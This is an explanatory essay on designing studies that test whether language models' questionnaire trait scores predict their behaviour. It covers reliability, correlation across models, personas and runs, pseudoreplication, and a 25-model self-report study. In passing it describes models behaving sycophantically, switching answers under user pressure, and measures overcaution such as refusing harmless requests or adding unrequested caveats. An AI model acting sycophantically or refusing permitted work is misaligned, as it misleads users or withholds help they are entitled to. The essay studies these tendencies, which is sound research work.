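# Study designs for testing whether trait scores predict behavior in language models

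## What a test of a trait-behavior link consists of

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. For some years researchers have given these models questionnaires on personality, values, morality and attitudes that psychologists wrote for people. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, review the results as a research field in its own right. Models readily complete the questionnaires, and their answers describe them as careful, friendly or calm. It is less clear whether a model that rates itself as careful also acts carefully when given a task. This matters in practice because giving a questionnaire takes much less work than testing behavior thoroughly.

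Published results differ on whether trait scores predict behavior. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) concluded that models' self-ratings do not reliably predict what they do. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026), by much the same team, found a clear association under some conditions and none under others. The later study added a second kind of questionnaire and varied the conversation in which the models answered it, so much of the difference in results comes from the study design.

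Every such study has a *trait score*, which is the number a model gets on a questionnaire about its own tendencies, averaged over items and runs. It also has a *criterion task*, whose outcome counts as the behavior the score should predict. A *trait-behavior link* is a statistical association between trait scores and task outcomes across a set of cases, and the researcher has to decide what counts as a case.

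### Asking a model about itself

Most questionnaires consist of Likert items: short statements such as "I tend to plan ahead", each with a scale of agreement. In Han and colleagues' study, the prompt (the text that the model receives) presents one statement with five options, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and instructs the model to reply with only a single number. The 44-item Big Five Inventory covers the broad dimensions that personality researchers most often use to describe how people differ: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeing with some statements lowers a trait score. For example, agreeing with the inventory's statement about being reserved lowers the extraversion score. The researcher subtracts the answers to such items from 6 before averaging.

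Items can also be much narrower. Kocielnik and colleagues contrast a Big Five-style item about whether the respondent is a cautious person with an item about whether the respondent intends to turn cards carefully in a particular card game.

In a careful study, researchers send each item in a fresh conversation. A model predicts each word from all the text before it, so when items share a conversation, each answer becomes part of the input for the next item, and forty answers may provide far fewer than forty independent measurements.

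Even in a fresh conversation, the answer can change from one run to the next, because the model computes a probability for every possible next word and the software draws one at random. Lowering the *temperature* setting makes the most likely word even more likely, and raising it evens out the probabilities. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model answers an item with 4 in 70 percent of runs and with 5 in the other 30 percent, for an average of 4.3. At temperature 0.5 it answers 4 about 84 percent of the time, for an average near 4.2, and at temperature 0 it always answers 4. The *seed* is the number that starts the random draws, and a new seed gives a new sample from the same probabilities.

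Wording also matters. The *system prompt* is a standing instruction that precedes the user's first message. Han and colleagues used three neutral system prompts (an empty line, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions") and ran each one three times at each of three temperatures, giving 27 answers per item. A *persona* is a description of a character for the model to play, such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate."

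A model's training also affects how it can be tested. A base model has only learned to continue text, so Han and colleagues had to end its prompt with the words "My rating is" so that a number would naturally come next. *Instruction tuning* is further training, on worked examples or human feedback, that gets a model to follow requests. Han and colleagues measured six traits, the Big Five and self-regulation, in six base models and their tuned versions. The tuned versions gave less variable scores on five of the traits. They then tested behavior only in tuned models.

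### Giving it something to do

The Columbia Card Task, a gambling game from research on human risk-taking, is an example of a criterion task. The prompt describes 32 face-down cards and states how many are good, how many are bad and how many points each kind adds or subtracts. The game ends when a bad card is turned over. The model replies with the number of cards it wants to turn over, from 0 to 32, and the researcher treats a higher number as more risk-taking.

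The prompt also tells the model to aim for the highest total, which creates a problem also found in research on people. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* cites the explanation that questionnaires ask about typical performance, whereas tasks call for maximum performance. The number of cards the model chooses may reflect a taste for risk, a calculation of the odds, or both.

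Another common task measures sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion. The model answers a moral dilemma with yes or no, then sees the same dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. The score is the share of dilemmas on which the model switches. Kocielnik and colleagues ran this task both in the same conversation as the questionnaire and in a separate one. Several models almost never switched when the conversation already contained their questionnaire answers, but switched 75 to 100 percent of the time when it didn't. A link found within a single conversation may therefore come from the questionnaire's effect on the task. Separate conversations are the better test of how a model will behave in use, where it won't have answered a questionnaire first.

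### Correlation, reliability and validity

The usual measure of a link is the correlation coefficient, *r*. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means that the two quantities have no straight-line relationship. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook excerpt, uses the example of a sociability score and the number of parties a person attends: if people with higher scores go to more parties, the correlation is positive. With *x* for the trait score, *y* for the behavior and a bar for the average over cases,

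r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, points out that correlations of .30 to .40 are enough to get 65 to 70 percent of either-or predictions right, compared with 50 percent by chance.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a score that reflects stable differences between cases and not measurement noise. Researchers can estimate it by measuring the same cases twice, or from how well the items of a questionnaire agree with one another. The standard index of agreement is Cronbach's alpha, which for *k* items is

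α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the item scores rise and fall together from case to case, the variance of the total score is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1.

Reliability is a share of the variation between cases, so it depends on the set of cases as well as the questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues computed alpha for the extraversion items within each of 11 models. Alpha averaged .86 across personas, close to the .88 typical of people, but .24 across reruns with different temperatures, seeds and neutral system prompts. One model, GPT-4o mini, pulled the rerun average down, and the median was a respectable .70. GPT-4o mini answered almost identically every time, so its answers were consistent but had almost no differences for a reliability coefficient to measure.

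*Validity* is the extent to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. A risk-taking score has predictive validity, the kind at issue here, if it predicts risky choices. A highly reliable score may still lack predictive validity.

Behavioral tasks tend to be noisier than trait questionnaires, at least in people. *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* reports a series of studies with about 1,500 participants in which risk-taking tasks had lower retest reliability than personality questionnaires. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* gives one reason, which psychologists call the reliability paradox. Experimenters designed many laboratory tasks to produce the same effect in nearly everybody, which makes those tasks poor at measuring differences between people.

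### How noise shrinks a correlation

Noise in either score pulls the observed correlation toward zero, by an amount that a short formula gives:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of trait score × reliability of behavior score)

Each score can be treated as a stable part plus random noise. If the noise in the trait score is unrelated to the noise in the behavior score, it doesn't change the numerator of the formula for *r* on average. But it increases the denominator, because it widens the spread of both scores, and this pulls *r* toward zero.

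If a trait score has a reliability of .9, a behavior score has a reliability of .4, and their true correlation is .5, the study will on average observe a correlation of .5 × √(.9 × .4) = .5 × .6 = .30. Even a perfect relationship would produce an observed correlation of only .60 with these instruments. A researcher who knows both reliabilities can divide the observed correlation by .6 to recover the .5, provided that the noise in one score is unrelated to the noise in the other. When the questionnaire and the task share a conversation or an odd system prompt, the same disturbance can shift both scores, and the observed correlation may be too high.

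Kocielnik and colleagues partly attribute their weakest result to noise. When the questionnaire and task were in one conversation, stated intentions correlated .47 with behavior on the sycophancy task but only .22 on the card task. In the runs with personas, the intention items were less reliable for the card task, with an alpha of .52 compared with .82 for sycophancy. Correcting for those alphas raises the correlations to roughly .52 for sycophancy and .31 for the card task, which narrows the gap only from .25 to .21. Most of the gap must therefore come from something else, such as noise in the card choices or a weaker link between intentions and behavior.

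### What counts as a strong link in people

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for the correlation of .20 to .30 that, by his account, researchers usually found when they related a questionnaire trait to anything other than another questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues use the bottom of that range, about .20, as the benchmark for a broad trait and a specific behavior. This is a stricter reading than Mischel's own words, and Funder notes that later work raised the supposed ceiling to .40. For laboratory tasks, even .20 can be too high. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a meta-analysis in which self-reported self-control correlated .10 on average with tasks of executive function, the mental skills behind planning and self-restraint. All these figures concern single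 measures of behavior. According to *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, traits are much better at predicting what people typically do over long periods, which is the argument for averaging over many tasks.

A stated intention predicts behavior better than a broad trait does. According to the Theory of Planned Behavior, people act on intentions, which depend on their attitude toward the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) pooled 185 tests of the theory. In the 48 that related intention to later behavior, the average correlation was .47.

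That number is a little high as a benchmark for models, because participants in most of the studies reported their own behavior. Armitage and Conner found that intention and perceived control together correlated .55 with self-reported behavior but .44 with behavior that others observed or that came from records. A model's play in a card game is observed behavior, so the fair comparison for intention alone is probably .44 or somewhat less.

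Funder argues that as an item becomes narrower and closer to the act, it predicts the act better, almost by definition, but explains it less. If a model that intends to play cautiously then does so, that finding is useful to someone concerned with card games. It gives little basis for guessing how the same model would handle a patient's medication or a client's savings. A broad trait score is attractive because it might provide that basis.

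### Why one model is not enough

Suppose a researcher tests one model once and gets an extraversion score of 4.1 and a choice of 14 cards. These two numbers can't show whether extraversion scores and card choices are linked. Each value equals its own average, so the formula for *r* gives zero divided by zero. Adding a second model hardly helps, because a straight line passes through any two points and *r* is therefore 1 or −1 (unless the two models tie on either measure). Asking the same model more items or having it play more games gives more precise averages, but if all the results are combined into one pair of averages, there is still only one data point.

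The precision of the estimated correlation depends on the number of independent cases. For an observed correlation of .30, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −.33 to .75 with 12 cases, and from about .04 to .53 with 54. With only 12 cases, this result cannot distinguish a sizable link from no link or from one in the opposite direction.

Studies use three designs, which differ in what counts as a case. In a *many-models design*, each case is a different model; Han and colleagues compared 12 instruction-tuned models. In a *many-personas design*, each case is a character description for the same model to play; Kocielnik and colleagues took 30 from PersonaHub, a large collection of such descriptions. In a *repeated-runs design*, each case is another run of the same model with a new seed, temperature or neutral system prompt; Kocielnik and colleagues used 27 combinations of these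 settings. The same questionnaire and card game can show a link across models but none across personas or runs, because each design varies something different.

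## Why models, personas and runs can give different answers

A researcher has to treat a language model either as one person or as a population to decide what counts as a case. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that this is awkward because psychologists use a test to learn about individuals but can check whether it works only by giving it to a group. A researcher could treat GPT-4 as one individual whose answers vary a little between runs, or treat the probabilities it computes for a prompt as a population, with each answer coming from a different member.

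### One individual or a population

Sühr and colleagues tried both views. Treating models as individuals, they gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and compared each model with about a million people who had completed it online. They measured how much each respondent tended to agree with statements regardless of content. A consistent respondent scores about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything scores 4. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 percent of people. The other two models both scored 1.5, which is very rare in people.

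One study treated each model as a population and had it answer a 60-item questionnaire as 100 different personas. The answers did not group into the five dimensions that appear in human data. The study also tested models without personas, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then gave the same answer to most items on every run, even at temperature 1, so there was too little variation to analyze.

In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) chose the population view because nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual. They collected 401 responses from each of three GPT models, at temperatures drawn at random between 0 and 1. One model still gave the same answer every time on several items, so they had to leave it out of the analysis.

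Personas provide more variation, but the researcher chooses them. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) objects that if personas serve as the individuals, the validation results may depend on which ones the researcher picked. It cites Löhn and colleagues and Sühr and colleagues for the view that the question remains open. Like most such studies, it treats each model as an individual.

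Ye and colleagues describe three study designs that support different claims. Testing many models at their default settings, each as an individual, gives information about the tendencies they acquired in training. Testing one model under many role-playing prompts shows how well it can take on different characters. A hybrid design treats the model as one entity but varies the wording of the prompt to show how consistent its answers are.

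A researcher can choose cases that match the claim being tested without settling what a model resembles. A company choosing between two models needs to know whether models with higher trait scores behave differently from models with lower ones. A developer who writes characters for a single model needs to know whether scores predict behavior across personas. An operator who hopes to use a questionnaire to detect when a deployed model is about to act rashly needs to know whether scores predict behavior across runs.

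### Splitting a score into parts

A simple equation shows why these links can differ. For one run of one model playing one persona,

trait score = grand mean + model effect + persona effect + run noise

The grand mean is the average over everything in the study. The model effect is how far a model's average lies above or below it, and the persona effect is the same for a persona. Suppose the average risk-taking score is 3.0, a model adds 0.4, a cautious persona subtracts 0.8 and chance adds 0.1. The score for that run is 2.7. Behavior has an equation of the same form, with its own values:

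behavior = grand mean + model effect + persona effect + run noise

In the card game, the average might be 15 cards. If the model lowers that by 2, the persona lowers it by 3, and chance raises it by 1, the result is 11 cards.

A many-models design tests whether model effects on the trait score correlate with model effects on behavior. A many-personas design tests the same for persona effects, and a repeated-runs design tests it for the variation that remains. These correlations can differ in size and even in sign because the effects have different causes. Model effects come from training, persona effects from an instruction, and run noise from random draws and changes of settings. Ye and colleagues cite research on the internal workings of models which found that the values a model expresses by default and those it expresses on instruction depended on partly different components. This is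 a reason to expect that a correlation across personas won't carry over to models without personas.

If the effects are unrelated, their variances add up to the total variance, and each source accounts for a share of it. The equation assumes that a persona shifts every model by the same amount. If the shift differs between models, the equation also needs an interaction term for each combination of model and persona.

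Interactions between model and item can be large. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had 10 models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as pleasantness and morality, five times each. They split the variance in ratings into differences between words that the models agreed on, each model's general leaning toward high or low ratings, the interaction between model and word (how a model's rating of a specific word departs from those two patterns), and noise. The interaction accounted for 16.9 percent of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8 percent for pleasantness to 34.0 percent for how strongly a word suggests a gender. Averaging over items to get a trait score removes much of this interaction, but a general leaning toward high ratings remains unless reversed items cancel it.

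### Why assigned personas dominate the variation

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most uneven splits of variance in self-report scores. Persona accounted for 92.3 percent of the variance, the wording of the persona prompt for 0.5 percent, and model for 0.3 percent, while 6.8 percent was unexplained.

The trait was attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), scored from 0 to 36 on 12 items from a clinical questionnaire. The study tested seven models: OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model played an adult with low, moderate or high ADHD symptoms, with each description worded three ways, and also answered without a persona. About 50 runs per combination produced 3,473 conversations.

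The average score was 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the high one, so the personas covered most of the scale. This is expected, because the persona descriptions include the same symptoms that the questionnaire covers. For example, the high persona "frequently" struggles to maintain attention, and one version sets inattention at 6 out of 7. A model can reproduce the levels that the researchers chose just by answering in line with its prompt.

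The persona share therefore depends heavily on how far apart those levels are. If the distances between the persona averages were half as large and nothing else changed, the share would fall to about 75 percent. Ordinary character descriptions that never mention attention would probably give a much smaller share.

The models' share of the variance, 0.3 percent, is also small partly because the personas added so much variance. Without personas, average scores ranged from 7.9 for DeepSeek to 17.9 for Claude, and the published averages and standard deviations imply that about 54 percent of the variance lay between models. DeepSeek had an unusually low average and erratic answers, and it accounts for about three fifths of both the variation between models and the variation between runs. Adding the personas raised the total variance from about 20 to about 128, so differences between models would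 have made up only about 8 percent of the total even if they had stayed as large as they were without personas.

The rest of the drop comes from the equation, in which Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues gave each model a single effect across all personas, with no interaction term. Gemini had the lowest average of the seven models as the low persona and the highest as the high persona. These deviations nearly cancel in a single model effect, so they end up in the residual variance. Within each persona condition, about 21 to 48 percent of the variance was between models. These figures are more informative than 0.3 percent for someone deciding which model to use.

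### How links at different levels combine

A correlation computed over all the data at once mixes the levels. Take the simplest case, in which *between* refers to differences among the models' averages and *within* to differences among personas and runs of the same model. The numerator of *r* is the sum of a between part and a within part, because deviations from a model's own average add up to zero within that model. Dividing both parts by the total spread of the two scores gives

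r(total) = √(share between, trait × share between, behavior) × r(between) + √(share within, trait × share within, behavior) × r(within)

Here a share is a fraction of the total variance, so each score's between and within shares add up to 1.

Suppose 20 percent of the variance in risk-taking scores lies between models, and 60 percent of the variance in card choices does. Models with higher scores turn over fewer cards, with r(between) = −.5. Within each model, personas with higher scores turn over more cards, with r(within) = +.3. Then

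r(total) = √(.2 × .6) × (−.5) + √(.8 × .4) × .3 = −.173 + .170 = −.003

A researcher who pooled everything would report no link, although there are two.

The pooled correlation also depends on how much of the variance lies between models. With the same two links, it would be −.42 if that share were .9 for both the trait and behavior, and +.18 if the share were .2 for the trait and .1 for behavior. A researcher can make the correlation more positive by writing more extreme personas, which increases the variance within models. Two studies of the same models can therefore report pooled correlations of opposite sign even when the underlying links are the same in both.

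The ADHD study provides a real example because each model also wrote a first-person account of a workday, which three other model instances rated for ADHD symptoms without seeing the persona. A written account is at best a weak stand-in for behavior. In all seven models, both the self-report and the ratings rose from the low to the moderate to the high persona. When the seven models had no persona, the correlation between self-report and ratings was about −.09, calculated from the averages that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues report. With only seven models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −.79 to .71, so a strong correlation in either direction is still possible.

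The formula has one term for each level, so it shows how pooling all these conversations would affect the correlation. Persona accounted for 89.5 percent of the variance in the ratings and model for 2.6 percent. The persona level gets a weight of √(.923 × .895) = .91, and the model level gets √(.003 × .026) = .009. The pooled correlation would be high but would provide almost no information about differences between models.

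### Robinson's states and Molenaar's individuals

The sociologist W. S. Robinson published the best-known demonstration of this problem in 1950. Using the 1930 US census, he found that states with a larger share of foreign-born residents tended to have a smaller share of illiterate people, with a correlation of −.53. Among individuals the correlation was +.12, so the foreign-born were slightly more likely to be illiterate. Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Robinson called a correlation between group averages an *ecological correlation*, and his equation linking it to the correlation among individuals is a rearrangement of the formula above.

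The same can happen with models in place of states. Suppose one developer trains its models to be cautious but also to have a lively tone, which leads them to describe themselves as adventurous. Adventurousness scores and bold behavior would then correlate negatively across models, even though a more adventurous persona could still make each model act more boldly.

The psychologist Peter Molenaar made a related argument in 2004 about research on people. Most psychological studies measure differences between people, but readers often take the results to describe how one person changes over time. Molenaar argued that this is justified only if everyone follows the same statistical rules, including the same average, and those rules stay constant over time. Such a process is called *ergodic*. Typing is a common example of one that isn't. People who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes because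 they have had more practice, but any one person who speeds up makes more mistakes.

A language model meets the condition of constancy better than a person does, because its runs draw on the same probabilities from day to day unless the developer updates it. But the other condition requires models to have the same averages, and a many-models design depends on those averages differing. A link between reported boldness and bold behavior across models is therefore no evidence that a model acts more boldly on the runs in which it reports being bolder.

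### Thousands of runs can still be one case

Rerunning a model is easy, and the extra rows of data can make a study look much larger than it is. In 1984 the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert introduced the term *pseudoreplication* for the mistake of counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. A hundred water samples from one lake give a good estimate for that lake, but even ten thousand can't show how lakes differ from one another.

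For the average score of models in general, with the same number of runs for each model, the standard error is

√(model variance / number of models + run variance / total number of runs)

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. In the ADHD study's conversations without a persona, the model variance was about 12 and the run variance about 9. With seven models and 344 runs, the standard error is √(12/7 + 9/344), or about 1.3 points. Treating the 344 runs as independent would give 0.24. More runs reduce only the second term, so a thousand times as many would still leave the standard error at about 1.3. Even that figure is too low, because the calculation treats the seven models as unrelated to one another.

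Whether a study makes this mistake depends on its claim. Ten thousand runs of GPT-4, each started afresh, count as ten thousand cases for a claim about how GPT-4 varies from run to run, but as only one case for a claim about whether trait scores distinguish careful models from careless ones. Similarly, a claim about personas in general that is based on Kocielnik and colleagues' 30 personas still depends on those 30, however many models and runs a researcher adds.

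### Separating the levels in a regression

A study with several models and several personas can estimate both links, as long as the analysis keeps them apart. The economist Yair Mundlak proposed a simple way to do this in 1978. A regression predicts an outcome from one or more other quantities and gives each a slope, which is the expected change in the outcome for a one-point increase. Mundlak's method adds each group's average as a second predictor:

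behavior = intercept + b × trait score + c × model's average trait score + model effect + error

Here *b* is the slope within models, and *c* is the slope across models minus the slope within them. An invented data set with three models and two personas illustrates this.

| Model | Persona | Risk-taking score | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cautious | 1.5 | 18 |
| A | Bold | 2.5 | 20 |
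| B | Cautious | 2.5 | 14 |
| B | Bold | 3.5 | 16 |
| C | Cautious | 3.5 | 10 |
| C | Bold | 4.5 | 12 |

Within every model, one more point on the questionnaire goes with two more cards. The models' average scores are 2, 3 and 4, and their average choices are 19, 15 and 11 cards, so across models one more point goes with four fewer cards. An ordinary regression on all six rows gives a slope of about −2.4, which is wrong for every model and also wrong for the comparison between models. Mundlak's regression fits the table exactly:

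cards = 27 + 2 × score − 6 × model's average score

The within-model slope is 2, and the slope across models is 2 − 6 = −4. If *c* were zero, the two slopes would be equal and pooling would do no harm. Testing whether *c* differs from zero therefore directly checks whether the levels agree.

Many researchers instead fit a regression that includes a random effect for model but leaves out the model's average score. Its single slope still blends the between-model and within-model slopes, even though the regression appears to account for the grouping. How much each slope contributes depends on the number of personas and runs and on how much the models differ.

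The within-model slope compares a model only with itself, so anything that stays the same about the model, including its size and training, can't produce a link between trait scores and behavior. Differences in these properties can produce a slope across models. The precision of that slope depends mainly on the number of models, which is three in the table.

Every model should play the same personas, because otherwise differences in the personas will show up as differences between the model averages. The analysis should also let the within-model slope vary from model to model. A single slope of zero could mean that questionnaire scores are unrelated to behavior in all the models, or that the link is positive in half of them and negative in the other half.

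## Comparing many models

In a many-models design, the researcher gives each model one trait score and one behavior score. The correlation between the two scores across models shows whether models with higher trait scores also show more of the behavior.

### From thousands of answers to two columns

The researcher first chooses the models and records the exact version of each, since a developer can change the model behind a product name. Every model then answers the same items several times, with the same prompt and temperature. For each model, the researcher averages the runs of each item, reverses the scores on reverse-keyed items, and averages across items to get one trait score. Every model also does the same tasks several times, and the researcher averages the outcomes to get one behavior score. The result is a table with one row per model and a column for each score.

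It is easier to see what drives the correlation after converting both columns to z-scores. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a model lies above or below the average of all the models. For *n* models,

r = Σ(z of trait score × z of behavior score) / (n − 1)

Each model contributes the product of its two z-scores to the correlation. The product is positive if the model is above average on both measures or below average on both, and negative if it is above on one and below on the other. A model close to the average on either measure contributes almost nothing, while a single model far from the average on both can determine the result.

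### What the correlation can tell a user

The design answers a practical question: if one model has a higher trait score than another, how likely is it to show more of the behavior? When both scores follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, the probability is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of zero gives 50 percent, the same as a coin toss. A correlation of .20 gives 56 percent, and .40 gives 63 percent. Funder's percentages for similar correlations are a little higher because they apply to measures with only two possible values.

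The correlation doesn't show whether the self-ratings are accurate. If every model rates its own caution one point too high, the average also rises by one point, so each model's distance from the average stays the same and *r* doesn't change.

### A questionnaire about what models do

Most studies of many models have used questionnaires written for people, so a weak link between trait scores and behavior has two possible explanations. Self-ratings may be uninformative, or human traits such as extraversion may poorly describe how models differ. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried to rule out the second explanation by writing items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody requested or refusing harmless requests.

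The 25 models came from 17 developers. Four developers supplied several models each:

- OpenAI: GPT-OSS 120B and three sizes of GPT-5.4 (the full model, Mini and Nano)
- Google: Gemma 3 27B and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 3.1
- Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5 and version 4.6 of both Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus
- DeepSeek: R1 and V3.2

The other 13 were Jamba Large 1.7, Qwen 3.5, Nova 2 Pro, Command A, Llama 4 Maverick, Phi 4, MiniMax M2.5, Mistral Large 3, Kimi K2.5, Nemotron 3 Super, Grok 4.20, MiMo-V2-Pro and GLM-5. Contreras registered a plan for the study, then collected the data in March and April 2026. Newer models have since replaced several of these. In September 2026, Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5, and AFP reported that OpenAI had begun to roll out GPT-6 Astra.

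Each model answered 300 items 30 times. Of these items, 240 were statements rated on a five-point agreement scale and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Contreras ran a factor analysis, a method that finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, on the 240 statements. It produced five groups, containing 100 of the statements in total, and Contreras named them responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Guardedness covers refusing and being wary of ambiguous requests, and verbosity covers preambles, caveats and offers of further help. Cronbach's alpha was at least .93 for every group. Scores from the first 15 runs correlated at least .965 with scores from the last 15, so random variation between runs hardly affected the trait scores.

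These scores are precise, but what they measure is less certain. Although the scenarios covered the same topics as the statements, the two formats produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −.07. A researcher who had used scenarios would therefore have compared behavior with different trait scores.

The items in each group are also all scored in the same direction, so nothing cancels out a general tendency to agree. A model gets a high score for responsiveness or deference by disagreeing with every statement in the group, and a high score for guardedness, boldness or verbosity by agreeing with every statement. Contreras raises this problem for boldness and verbosity, but the published scoring directions show it for all five groups. In the responsiveness group, a model raises its score by disagreeing that it follows instructions exactly as stated and also by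 disagreeing that it treats instructions as a starting point, although these statements are close to opposites.

Some of the differences between models may reflect how readily they agree with a statement, whatever it describes. The correlations among the trait scores are also consistent with this. Responsiveness correlated −.63 with boldness and .43 with deference, and deference correlated −.64 with guardedness. A general tendency to agree would produce a correlation with the same sign in each case.

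### How people and other models rated the behavior

To sample behavior, Contreras wrote 20 prompts in the style of ordinary users, four for each trait. In one deference prompt, the user plans to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner and asks if the model has any thoughts. In a guardedness prompt, the user requests a thriller scene in which the hero obtains a fake driver's license, and in a verbosity prompt, the user only asks when the Roman Empire fell. Each model responded to each prompt five times, giving 2,500 responses.

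A group of 151 people recruited online rated 300 of these responses. They used a five-point scale to rate five statements, one for each trait. One statement, for example, was that the AI had held back from fully engaging with the request. This produced 906 sets of ratings, with a median of 37 per model. Three language models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, served as judges and rated all 2,500 responses on the same statements, except that no judge rated a model from its own developer.

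The table gives the correlations across the 25 models, along with the reliability of the average human rating.

| Trait | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
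| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

The mean correlation between self-reports and human ratings was .09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −.07 to .18. With a correlation of .09, the model with the higher trait score would also get the higher human rating in about 53 percent of pairs of models. For four of the traits, correcting for unreliability changes the correlations little, and they then range from −.18 to .26.

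Agreement between the humans and the judges averaged .51, which shows that the models' responses differed in ways observers could detect. That figure is a high benchmark for a questionnaire, though, because the judges rated all the responses that the humans saw. An unusually long answer could raise both sets of ratings, but it would not affect a questionnaire answered in a separate conversation.

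The human raters also saw only 7 to 19 different responses from each model, so no model's average human rating covers all 20 prompts, and the mix of prompts differs between models. A model can look guarded partly because more of its rated responses were about fake licenses. The judges avoided this problem by rating every model on every prompt, but their ratings still correlated only .13 on average with self-reports. Counts taken directly from the text gave similar results; verbosity scores, for example, correlated .12 with the number of words a model wrote. The way Contreras sampled responses for the human raters is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the weak correlations.

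### Guardedness and verbosity

Guardedness is the most informative of the weak results because the human ratings were most reliable for it. Llama 4 Maverick's trait score was slightly below average, with a z-score of −0.32, but its human rating was far above average, at 1.92. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the lowest trait scores, at −1.98, and a human rating slightly above average, at 0.27. Each model's two scores have opposite signs, so both models lower the correlation.

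However, the average covers all 20 prompts, including questions about crocodiles and litter boxes that give a model little reason for caution. On the four prompts written to bring out guardedness, self-reports correlated .35 with human ratings. This is weak evidence of a link, because the confidence interval ran from −.05 to .62 and each model had only six to nine ratings on average. Still, it is a reason not to dismiss guardedness scores as predictors of caution where caution is relevant.

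An earlier version of the analysis reported a positive link between guardedness scores and behavior, but Contreras had left out a basic step, reversing the items that ran against the rest of their group. The uncorrected guardedness scores correlated −.42 with the corrected ones, so they tended to rank the models in the opposite order. The link disappeared after the correction.

Verbosity was the exception, with a correlation of .40 between self-reports and human ratings (confidence interval −.18 to .70). Because the ratings were noisy, even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of about .56, so the corrected estimate is .71.

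Much of the correlation between self-reported and human-rated verbosity depends on one model. GPT-5.4 Nano had the lowest score on both measures, with a z-score of −3.72 for self-report and −1.77 for human ratings. The product of these two scores is about 6.6, while the products for all 25 models add up to about 8.4. The scores published for individual models give a correlation of .35, slightly below the reported .40, and it drops to .11 without GPT-5.4 Nano. When Contreras dropped one developer at a time, the lowest correlation was .20. The questionnaire did identify an unusually terse model, which could be useful, but there is little evidence that it can rank the other 24.

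### Model judges as the criterion

Many researchers use language models as judges because these models can rate thousands of responses quickly, but relying on them can overstate how well self-reports predict behavior. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with human ratings. A researcher using only the judges would have concluded that, in a pair of models, the one with the higher self-report score is more responsive about 68 percent of the time. Based on the human ratings, the figure is about 56 percent.

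One possible explanation is that the judges and the tested models have had similar training. Developers train many models to produce text that people or other models rate as helpful, so a judge and a tested model could learn to associate the same kinds of language with helpfulness. These associations would affect both the judge's ratings and the tested model's self-report, and the two would correlate even if human readers noticed no such pattern.

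Contreras checked whether the data could instead come from a single quality that all three measures pick up to different degrees. Suppose that quality correlates *a* with self-reports, *b* with the judges' ratings and *c* with human ratings, and that none of these is negative. Self-reports and human ratings would then correlate at *ac*. The other two correlations would be *ab* and *bc*, and their product, *ab*²*c*, can't exceed *ac* because *b*² is at most 1. So if a single quality explained the data, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings would be at least .53 × .59, or about .31, but it was .18. With 25 models, though, this shortfall could be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero.

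A direct comparison of .53 with .18 gave a *p* value of .042, so a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time if the true correlations were equal. The study tested five traits, and this result would not be significant after correcting for all five tests. The scores published for individual models also give a correlation of only about .24 between self-reports and judges, well below the reported .53. The responsiveness result is therefore a good reason to check model judges, but it does not reliably show how misleading their ratings are.

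The usual checks might not reveal a bias that the judges share. Judges from different developers can agree because they have the same bias. Adjusting for response length, formatting and exclamation marks raised the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings to .67. Length did strongly affect the judges' verbosity ratings, which correlated .87 with word count, compared with .44 for the human ratings. Verbosity meant giving more information than the user had requested, so a long response to a complicated request isn't necessarily verbose.

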